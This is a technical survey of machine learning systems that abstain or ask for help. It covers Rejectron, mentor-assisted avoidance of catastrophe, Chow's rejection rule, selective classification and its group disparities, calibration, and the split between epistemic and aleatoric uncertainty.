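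The system must see the test set in advance, because an adversary who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can fill the test set with copies of it. Each copy may look normal by itself, but a dense cluster of test inputs where there was no training data is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019, which could miss the abnormalities caused by COVID-19. Reviewing the scans as a group might still reveal the new disease, even if too late for the first patients.

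The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches the hypothesis class for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again among the remaining inputs. It stops when it finds no such classifier.

At that point, h answers at most a fraction ε of the test inputs wrongly. If it answered more of them wrongly, the true rule would be a rule of the kind Rejectron was looking for, so the search would have continued. Wrongful abstentions are also rare, because two rules that agree on all the training examples are unlikely to disagree on many fresh inputs from the same distribution. Unlike a learner that requires unanimity, Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect only a few test inputs.

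The error rate and the rate of wrongful abstention are both of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better on some classes. For d = 2, n = 10,000 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula limits each rate to about 7.6%. The total number of abstentions has no limit, because an adversary may have replaced every test input.

Noise weakens the guarantee. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of the inputs, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and wrongful abstentions below the order of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where the training data underrepresents some people. A face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned faces might abstain mainly on dark-skinned ones, which can itself be harmful. They recommend collecting more diverse data or, in some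 cases, not using machine learning at all.

### When one mistake can end the run

In a mixed stream, 31 mistakes in a million rounds would be a good result, but even one may be too many for a robot beside a stairwell. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents that can make irreparable errors but have access to a mentor. In each round, the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action that the agent then takes.

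The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has a high average payoff but only a 37% chance of surviving them all. To survive with 99% probability, it needs an average risk of about 1 in 100,000 per round.

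*Regret* is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of them. The agent never observes the payoffs, so, as in KWIK, it gets information only when it declines to act on its own judgement.

To act without asking, the agent has to apply what it learned in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*:

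|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the payoff, π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. Suppose the mentor shows a surgical robot the right dose for a 70 kg patient, and L is 0.001 per kilogram. Giving the same dose to an otherwise identical 72 kg patient changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption alone is not enough. If an agent asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe in some environment where the mentor never would. Their proof uses random numbers between 0 and 1 as the situations and divides this range into many sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no information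 about the safe action in the next.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and at most 1,000 questions, and L = 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. The average risk per wrong action is only 0.000025, but together these actions reduce the probability of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

In this construction, the number of sections and the VC dimension of the mentor's possible policies both grow with the length of the run. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by restricting those policies to a known class with either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. If only the VC dimension is finite, the adversary must also choose a distribution of inputs for each round that makes no region more than a fixed number of times as likely as under uniform sampling.

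Their algorithm combines two safeguards:

- It gives each policy in the class a weight, picks one at random according to the weights, and asks the mentor at random intervals. After these random checks, it lowers the weights of policies that disagreed with the mentor. This limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do.
- Before following the chosen policy, it looks for a nearby situation in which the mentor demonstrated the same action. If there is none, it asks. By local generalisation, this limits the risk of any single wrong action.

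When each situation is described by n numbers, the agent makes T^(1/(2n+1)) wrong choices, each with a risk of at most T^(−2/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The total risk is therefore of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), so it approaches zero even though the number of wrong choices grows. A KWIK learner also tolerates small errors, but its tolerance ε is fixed before the run.

The number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds (T = 1,000,000) and a situation described by one number (n = 1), these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten numbers, they give a regret of 0.52 and 720,000 questions. The method avoids a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of switches on a machine or digits in a code, but it requires that very few numbers describe the situation.

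### Earning reward as well as surviving

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to Markov decision processes in which some actions are irreversible. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two indistinguishable doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can guarantee a good outcome without outside information.

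Many earlier guarantees, like the one for Rmax, avoid this problem by judging the agent only from its current state. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start in the same state. They prove that, under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks a question both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible states. They do this by showing that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment covered by the earlier model also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

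The bound on the total shortfall is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so it too weakens quickly as n grows. Earlier methods with mentors avoided this dependence on n by assuming a finite number of states, but their bounds grew in proportion to that number. Unlike the newer method, an earlier one that Vanessa Kosoy published in 2019 allows its agent to eventually outperform an imperfect mentor, as long as the mentor always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action.

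### What distance and mentor have to provide

The agent doesn't need to be given L or the distance function, but nearby situations must call for similar actions. Distances between raw images seldom meet this requirement. On a paper form, for example, one short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7 while changing very few pixels. Local generalisation could then hold only with a very large L, which would make the guarantee useless. Plaut and colleagues suggest using a detector of unfamiliar inputs to supply the distance, but the guarantee then depends on whether the detector's scores reflect how dangerous it is to copy an action.

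The assumption can't be dropped altogether. If every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent must make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding every mistake is impossible in general without constant supervision, even for classes of finite VC dimension and inputs that are not too concentrated.

The mentor must also be available in every round and answer before the agent acts. This is realistic for a surgeon supervising a slow procedure, but less so for the backup driver of a car at motorway speed, who may have only a second to respond. The theory limits only the number of questions, so a driver whom the car consults once a week still has to watch the road all week. Since regret is measured against the mentor, an agent with a reckless mentor can have almost no regret and still be nearly certain to crash. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to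 use the system if no mentor can be found who is almost always safe.

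## Abstaining at a price: rejection costs and the error rate among answers

When neither a mistake nor an abstention is catastrophic, a designer can assign a penalty to each and have the system answer or abstain, whichever has the lower expected penalty. C. K. Chow worked out how to do this for machines that read characters, in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Chow's method assumes that the system knows the probability of every possible label for each input.

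Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most probable label has probability p, answering with it has an expected cost of 1 − p. That is no worse than abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, so the system should answer when

p ≥ 1 − c

With c = 0.1, the form-reader should answer only if its top label has a probability of at least 0.9. If an image is a 7 with probability 0.95, answering "7" has an expected loss of 0.05, half the loss from abstaining. At probability 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2, twice the loss from abstaining. With only two labels, the top one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a system should never abstain if c is above 0.5.

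When some mistakes cost more than others, the single threshold becomes two. Suppose missing a disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and referring the patient to a specialist costs 0.5. If the probability of disease is q, the expected cost is 10q for answering "healthy" and 1 − q for answering "diseased". The program should answer "healthy" when q is at most 0.05, answer "diseased" when q is at least 0.5, and refer the patient otherwise.

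Chow's ⊥ means something different from the ⊥ in KWIK. A KWIK learner that has established that a coin is fair answers 0.5 and stops abstaining. Chow's rule can only predict heads or tails when it answers, and with c = 0.1 it abstains on that coin forever, because more tosses won't change the odds. The rule takes the probabilities as given and does not allow for the learner having them wrong.

### Building the price into training

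In practice the probabilities are unknown. A system could estimate them and then apply Chow's threshold, but this solves a harder problem than necessary. With c = 0.1 and two labels, the system only needs to determine whether the probability of a given label is below 0.1, above 0.9 or in between. *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008) showed how to train a classifier to make that distinction directly.

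Their classifier computes a number f(x) for each input. A clearly positive number means one label, a clearly negative number means the other, and a number near zero means ⊥. Ideally, training would minimise the total cost of mistakes and abstentions, but this total jumps as f(x) crosses a threshold, and functions with such jumps are hard to minimise. Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, avoid the same problem by minimising the *hinge loss*, which changes gradually. Bartlett and Wegkamp made the hinge loss steeper for wrong answers:

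- loss(z) = 1 − az if z < 0
- loss(z) = 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1
- loss(z) = 0 if z ≥ 1

Here z is f(x) if the true label is positive and −f(x) if it is negative, and a = (1 − c)/c. For c = 0.1, a is 9.

Raising f(x) from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 1 if the label is positive and raises it by 9 if the label is negative. If the label is positive with probability η, this lowers the expected loss only when η > 9(1 − η), which means η > 0.9. By the same argument, lowering f(x) to −1 helps only if η < 0.1. Between these cut-offs, the best value is 0. With enough data and a flexible enough hypothesis class, minimising this loss therefore reproduces Chow's rule without estimating η. The ordinary hinge loss has a = 1, so both cut-offs fall at 0.5, leaving no range of η in which to abstain. One drawback is that the loss depends on c, so changing c requires retraining.

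### Answer rate and selective risk

The rejection cost is often unknown, but a hospital may know that it will accept at most 2% wrong answers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts Chow's approach with a model in which the system should answer as often as possible while keeping its error rate within a target. The *answer rate* is the share of inputs the system answers, and the *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers.

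If the probabilities are known, both approaches rank inputs in the same order. For any given answer rate, the system makes the fewest errors on average by answering the inputs whose top labels are most probable. The rejection cost or the target only determines how probable the top label must be for the system to answer.

The table below lists ten predictions from highest to lowest confidence score. Each row gives the answer rate and selective risk of a system that answers that input and all those above it. The last column gives what the selective risk would be if the system had ranked all seven correct predictions above the three wrong ones.

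| Score | Prediction | Answer rate | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.85 | right | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.78 | right | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.62 | right | 90% | 22% | 22% |
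| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against answer rate, also called coverage. The best point on it depends on the penalty for abstaining. If each abstention adds a penalty of 0.1, answering three inputs in this sample gives the lowest total penalty, 0.7. If each adds 0.3, answering seven gives the lowest total, 1.9, from one mistake and three abstentions.

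Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Averaging the ten values gives an area of about 0.153, compared with 0.065 for the perfect ranking. The difference, 0.088, measures how much the system loses by ranking its predictions badly.

Raising the confidence threshold doesn't always lower the error rate among answers. In the table, raising it from 0.78 to 0.92 increases the selective risk from 14% to 25%, because the three predictions this removes are all correct. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than all the predictions above it taken together. Designers can check this condition on labelled data before they rely on a threshold.

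### Zero errors without noise

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) introduced the name "selective classification" and studied which combinations of answer rate and selective risk are achievable. When the problem is realisable and the labels are noise-free, a system can reach zero selective risk by answering only where every rule in the version space agrees, as in Rivest and Sloan's reliable learning.

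For a finite class H and i.i.d. examples, the answer rate then approaches 100% as the training set grows. Every rule in the version space fits the training examples, so none of those examples lies where the rules disagree. Take any set of rules that disagree on more than a fraction ε of inputs. As in the PAC proof, the chance that m random examples all miss the area of disagreement is at most e^(−εm). The version space is one of at most 2^|H| possible sets of rules, so the chance that it disagrees on more than a fraction ε of inputs is at most 2^|H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system abstains on at most a fraction

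(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of inputs. With 1,000 rules and δ = 0.01, this is about 7% after 10,000 examples and 0.7% after 100,000. Guaranteeing an abstention rate of 5% takes about 14,000 examples, whereas a PAC learner needs only 231 to guarantee an error rate of 5%. By these bounds, replacing errors with abstentions takes about 60 times as much data.

For an infinite class, more data may not raise the answer rate at all. For the machine part that fails only within a narrow band of temperatures, the remaining rules give conflicting predictions for every new temperature, however many safe readings came before, so the answer rate stays at zero.

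Noise also rules out a guarantee of zero errors. The method in El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011) instead aims to match the predictions of the best rule in the class, and abstains where it can't determine that rule's prediction. Under certain conditions on the noise and the class, it abstains on a smaller share of inputs as data accumulate. But the best rule may still be wrong, and the method has to find the rule with the fewest errors on noisy data, which is computationally hard for most classes.

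### Thresholds for neural networks

Neural networks are too flexible for unanimity to be useful, so most abstention methods for them use confidence scores instead. The last step of a typical network, the *softmax*, turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is the confidence score.

These numbers look like probabilities, but training doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, so Chow's threshold may be wrong for them. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead choose the threshold by testing it on labelled examples not used in training. Given a trained network and a target error rate, their algorithm searches for a low threshold at which the selective risk is still provably below the target.

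Suppose there are 1,000 such examples and the guarantee may fail with probability 0.05. The algorithm finds the threshold by repeated halving, which takes about ten tests, so each test may fail with probability 0.005. If one threshold leaves 500 answers and all of them are correct, the true error rate could still be above zero. A system with error rate r gives 500 correct answers in a row with probability (1 − r)^500, which falls to 0.005 when r is about 1.1%. The algorithm can therefore guarantee 1.1%, but not 1%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence while answering almost 60% of the images. (They counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's top five.)

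The guarantee doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities. If the scores are uninformative, the algorithm can't find a threshold that gives both a low error rate and a useful answer rate.

Softmax scores also require a fixed list of labels, but captions have no such list, and many captions can suit the same picture. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a caption by comparing it with the captions of similar images in a separate collection.

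In 2019 Geifman and El-Yaniv published SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain during training. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes it as a network with a shared body and three outputs, or heads. One head predicts the label, and another gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the network answers. Training minimises the error on the answered inputs, with a penalty if the answer rate falls below a chosen level. The third head labels every input, so that the shared body doesn't learn only from the easy ones. Deep Gamblers, also from 2019, instead adds abstention (⊥) to the network's list of labels.

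### Better selection or a better classifier?

Early comparisons favoured these methods. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) lists error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and adds a method of its own that uses the network's predictions to adjust the training labels:

| Method | Error when answering 90% | Error when answering everything |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 2.89% | 6.79% |
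| SelectiveNet | 2.43% | 6.79% |
| Deep Gamblers | 2.19% | 6.12% |
| Self-adaptive training | 1.93% | 6.05% |

The last two methods also make fewer errors when they never abstain, so at least part of their advantage comes from better classification.

In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained SelectiveNet on 100 classes of ImageNet, then ignored the head used to decide whether to answer and ranked the same network's predictions by their softmax scores. Selecting by softmax score worked better. They concluded that SelectiveNet and similar methods perform well because their training produces a better classifier, not because of how they choose what to answer.

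Some researchers still defend learned abstention. *AbstainGNN* (2026) reports average reductions in selective risk of 4.8% to 16.8% compared with other methods on five datasets of molecules and social networks. But a lower error at a fixed answer rate could come from better selection or a better classifier, and separating the two requires swapping scores, as Feng and colleagues did.

If the underlying model is fixed, abstaining can raise accuracy only through the choice of which problems to answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate the probability that a language model's final answer to a mathematics problem will be correct, based on the model's internal state as it works. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward. The system stops and abstains as soon as the estimated probability falls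 below that reward, which applies Chow's rule at every step. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3 solved 16% when it always answered. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the simpler selection methods tested.

### Why calibration isn't enough

A network is *calibrated* if its scores match its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibration makes a score easier to interpret, but a calibrated score isn't necessarily useful for choosing what to answer. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores can't separate right predictions from wrong ones.

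Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured the gap between real systems and one that ranks its inputs perfectly. They attribute the gap to noise in the labels, a classifier too weak for the task, poor ranking, the limited size of the test set, and practical problems such as incomplete training or distribution shift. Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change the gap, because the system still answers the same inputs at each answer rate.

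The most common method of recalibration, *temperature scaling*, divides all the raw outputs by one number before the softmax. With more than two labels, this can change how inputs rank by score, though it rarely does. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one input's score falls from 0.576 to 0.411 and another's from 0.512 to 0.428, so the second overtakes the first. In tests on CIFAR-100 with three sizes of network, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because the average can put predictions in a new order. Calibration and ranking can even change in opposite directions, one improving while the other gets worse. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), combining several networks had this effect on the calibration error and the area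 under the risk–coverage curve.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions. The gap here is the area between the real curve and the one for a perfect ranking. If a model with accuracy a ranked its predictions at random, that area would be −a·ln a, which gives a baseline for comparison:

| Model and test | Accuracy | Gap | Gap with random ranking | Real gap as a share of random |
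|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

The larger model has a smaller gap on both tests because it makes fewer errors. Relative to random ranking, it is no better at identifying them. Cattelan and Silva reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers in *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023). Some accurate networks had very poor confidence scores, which they corrected without retraining by rescaling the raw outputs for each input to a standard size and using the largest as the score. After the correction, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed when allowed to abstain.

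Ranking is hardest where the labels are in doubt. For the smaller Gemma model, the gap was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions with the clearest answers and 0.316 on the quarter with the noisiest. Random ranking gives a gap of at most 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence was almost useless for deciding when to abstain.

### Groups hidden by the average

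A guarantee on selective risk is an average over all the answered inputs, so it can hold while the system fails a minority of users. Suppose the form-reader has learned to rely on the bar through a 7, and that it now meets 1,000 sevens, of which 100 are uncrossed:

| | Error when answering everything | Answered above the threshold | Error among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed sevens | 45 of 900 (5%) | 850 | 9 (1%) |
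| Uncrossed sevens | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| All | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) | 900 | 44 (4.9%) |

The threshold more than halves the overall error rate and meets a 5% target, but people who don't cross their sevens are worse off than before. The form-reader is most confident about an uncrossed seven when it misreads it as a 1, so removing the least confident predictions removes many of the correct ones for these sevens.

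Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that across five image and text datasets, abstaining raised average accuracy but often widened the accuracy gaps between groups, and it lowered accuracy for some groups. The problem was worst where a network had learned a misleading shortcut.

One remedy is to set and test a separate threshold for each group. This requires knowing which group each input belongs to and having enough labelled examples from every group. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 correct answers in a row from that group. If the group makes up 1% of users, that means collecting about 30,000 random examples. Separate thresholds may also make the system abstain on most of a group's inputs, which is a poor result if abstaining means a long wait for a human decision.

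Jones and colleagues had more success when they changed the classifier, training networks to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting results separately for each group, partly because an institution could claim uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve.

### When the inputs change

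The guarantee also assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the examples used to set the threshold. A threshold that gave a 2% error rate at one hospital may give a far higher rate at another with different scanners, and no one will notice the increase unless they check the system's answers.

Rabanser and Papernot's experiments suggest that networks can't be relied on to avoid errors on unfamiliar images by becoming less confident and answering fewer of them. They tested networks on photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage, and on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the damage increased, the networks' ranking of their answers fell further short of a perfect one, because they gave high scores to more of their errors.

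Fresh labelled examples are enough to set a new threshold if only the error rate at each score has changed, but they don't help if the score no longer ranks the predictions properly. Doku tested this with film ratings, using the number of past ratings to measure confidence. This measure worked well for new users and films, where the problem was a lack of data. It failed when the system had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, since a long history may describe tastes that have since changed. In that case, raising the threshold lowered accuracy at three points on the curve, the same number as when the system abstained at random. Scores based on disagreement between several models, or on how recent the data were, reduced the number to one or two.

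## Telling ignorance apart from noise

A probability of one half can express ignorance or knowledge. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar coin might put the chance of heads at 0.5 because they have no evidence either way. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the estimate is still 0.5, but now there is good evidence for it. Chow's rule treats the two situations alike, while a KWIK learner abstains only in the first.

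To represent the difference, a system needs a distribution over the coin's possible biases, often a Beta distribution, as well as a probability of heads. Beta(1,1) gives equal weight to every bias between 0 and 1. Each head adds 1 to the first number and each tail adds 1 to the second, so 500 of each produce Beta(501,501). Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are about 0.29 and 0.016. One more head would move the estimate to 0.667 for the new coin and to 0.5005 for the familiar one.

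The spread of the distribution over a coin's possible biases represents epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more tosses. Only aleatoric uncertainty would remain if the bias were known exactly.

The boundary between ignorance and noise depends on what the system can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin in the air could predict how it lands better than chance. Uncertainty that is noise to a system that only counts heads would therefore be ignorance to one with a high-speed camera. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the distinction but also notes that measuring extra features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. For example, seeing a writer's other digits might help a system identify an ambiguous one.

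### Four ways to represent ignorance

The Beta distribution is an example of a *posterior*, a probability distribution over hypotheses that the system updates with Bayes' rule as data arrive. For a coin, each update takes one addition per toss. A hypothesis for a neural network is a setting of perhaps millions of weights, so computing the posterior exactly is infeasible and researchers approximate it.

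An *ensemble* is a small collection of networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The system treats an answer as known if the members give similar predictions for the input, and can abstain if they disagree.

A system can also keep a *set of probability distributions* without ranking them by probability. Before any toss, the set contains every bias from 0 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, Hoeffding's inequality narrows the set, at 95% confidence, to biases from 0.457 to 0.543. The width of this range measures the system's ignorance. Beta(1,1) is a stronger assumption than the full range from 0 to 1, because it makes a bias between 0.4 and 0.5 exactly as likely as one between 0.8 and 0.9.

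Designers can also train a network to estimate its own uncertainty. For each input, the network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution instead of a single probability. If there are more than two labels, it outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. This needs only one pass through one network, so it takes much less computation than an ensemble, but it is hard to find a training method that makes the uncertainty estimates meaningful.

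### Splitting the entropy

With a posterior or an ensemble, a standard formula divides the total uncertainty of a prediction into two parts. It uses *entropy*, written H, which measures how unpredictable a label is. For two labels, entropy is 1 bit when both have probability 0.5, about 0.47 bits when one has probability 0.9, and zero when one is certain. If θ stands for a hypothesis, or a member of the ensemble, and y for the label, then

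H(average prediction) = average over θ of H(prediction of θ) + I(y; θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the separate predictions is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the *mutual information*, is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is how much the entropy would fall, on average, if the correct θ were known.

Suppose an ensemble of two form-readers gives each of these images an average probability of 0.5 of being a 7:

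| Probability of "7" from each member | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1 and 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The top row fits the ambiguous scrawl, and the bottom row fits the uncrossed seven, where the bar rule and the top-stroke rule give opposite answers. A system that uses only the average would treat all three images alike. A system that computes both terms could request a label when mutual information is high, and pass the image to someone who has the rest of the form when expected entropy is high.

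For the coin, mutual information is 0.28 bits before any toss and 0.0007 bits after 1,000 balanced ones. The first figure is oddly low for a learner that knows nothing about the coin. The other 0.72 bits of uncertainty count as noise, because most of the biases that Beta(1,1) allows would leave the next toss fairly unpredictable.

### Training a network to report its own ignorance

Ordinary training leads a network towards accurate probabilities by minimising a well-chosen loss. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the same approach fails for a network that outputs a distribution over probabilities.

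Several methods score such a distribution by the average loss of the probabilities it contains. With squared error, a label y of 1 for heads or 0 for tails, and a reported distribution over the bias θ,

average of (θ − y)² = (mean of θ − y)² + variance of θ

The variance adds to the loss whichever label comes up, so the loss is lowest when the network predicts zero variance. After one head and one tail, the distribution with the lowest loss puts all its weight on a bias of exactly 0.5, which represents complete certainty that the coin is fair. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same happens at every sample size and for any convex loss, including the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers.

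Each label records the outcome of one toss, not the coin's bias, so we cannot tell from any label whether the reported spread was too wide or too narrow.

A common remedy adds a penalty, with weight λ, for straying from the uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small, the network still reports complete certainty, and if it is too large, the reported distribution never settles on the true bias. Their theorems do not rule out that a value in between could work, but their simulation suggests that the result would depend heavily on which value is chosen. On a scale from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for complete ignorance, the reported uncertainty after ten tosses of a fair coin was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and 9.6 with λ = 1.

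Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, avoid this problem by collecting two independent answers for every input. They train a model to predict both answers, letting it see one while it predicts the other. If the model's probabilities for an input are already correct, seeing one answer won't change its prediction of the other, so a change is a sign of ignorance rather than noise.

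Suppose half the coins in a box land heads 90% of the time, the other half land heads 10% of the time, and the model can't tell them apart. It should predict heads with probability 0.5, just as for a box of fair coins. But once it has seen one toss land heads, the coin is probably of the 90% kind, and the probability that a second toss of the same coin lands heads rises to 0.82. For fair coins it would stay at 0.5. Johnson and colleagues turn this change into an estimate of the variance of the true probabilities:

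P(heads) × (P(heads, given one head) − P(heads)) = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16

The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, which is how far each coin's bias is from 0.5. Johnson and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any model whose predictions of pairs are calibrated, without assumptions about the hypothesis class or a prior.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its squared error at 0.014, but its real error was 0.053. The better of two models trained on pairs estimated 0.054, and its real error was 0.052. The researchers then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. The ensemble's real error rose to 0.148, but its estimate stayed at 0.014. The model trained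 on pairs estimated 0.153, and its real error was 0.150.

A system can also use the method to decide when not to act. In a simulated task, experts crossed a frozen lake while avoiding an unsafe patch, which was visible to the model in only half the runs. When the patch was hidden, the model sometimes crossed it while imitating the experts. Filtering out actions with too much epistemic uncertainty made the model take a safe route instead.

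This reply to Bengs and colleagues works only where a second answer is available for the same input. Two people can label the same photograph, but whether a patient relapses in a given year can be observed only once. As with confidence thresholds, the estimate may also be wrong for inputs unlike those in training.

### Whether the split is coherent

In 2025, two papers at the same conference, ICML, argued that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself confused.

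Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, describe a learner that has narrowed the probability of "yes" in a yes/no problem to either 0 or 1, as when a coin is known to have either two heads or two tails. By the entropy formula, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of 1 bit, because the two hypotheses give opposite predictions. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses remain. By that standard it is close to its minimum, since the learner has ruled out every other probability. It would be highest under a uniform distribution over all probabilities from 0 to 1, for which the entropy formula gives only 0.28 bits.

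Disagreement among the remaining hypotheses seems more useful than their number for deciding whether to answer now, because any prediction for this coin would be a guess. Their number is a better measure of how much the learner has already learned.

Another objection is that epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, are hard to separate in practice. In experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates were about as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the epistemic ones, which are meant for that purpose. A system that uses both estimates to send some inputs to a labeller and others to a specialist may therefore be relying on what is effectively a single measure.

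Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many distinct quantities. They propose defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action in a given decision. The reducible part is how much that loss would fall, on average, with further data. Calculating this reduction requires specifying the loss, the learning method and how the new data would be collected.

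Their definition can be applied to Chow's problem, with a penalty of 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for abstaining. For an unfamiliar coin with a Beta(1,1) distribution, the best action is to abstain, so the uncertainty is 0.1. If unlimited tosses revealed the bias, the system would answer only when the bias was below 0.1 or above 0.9. This has a probability of 0.2, and the average loss when answering would be 0.05. The expected loss would fall to 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.09. Only 0.01 of the 0.1 is reducible, so tossing this coin before betting on it would help very little. For the coin with two heads or two tails, a single toss would remove the whole 0.1.

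Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty further data will remove, especially when the model has seen few examples. Yet when they used it to choose which examples to label next, it worked better than total entropy. They suggest that mutual information is better at predicting what a model will learn from the next example than what it will learn in the long run.

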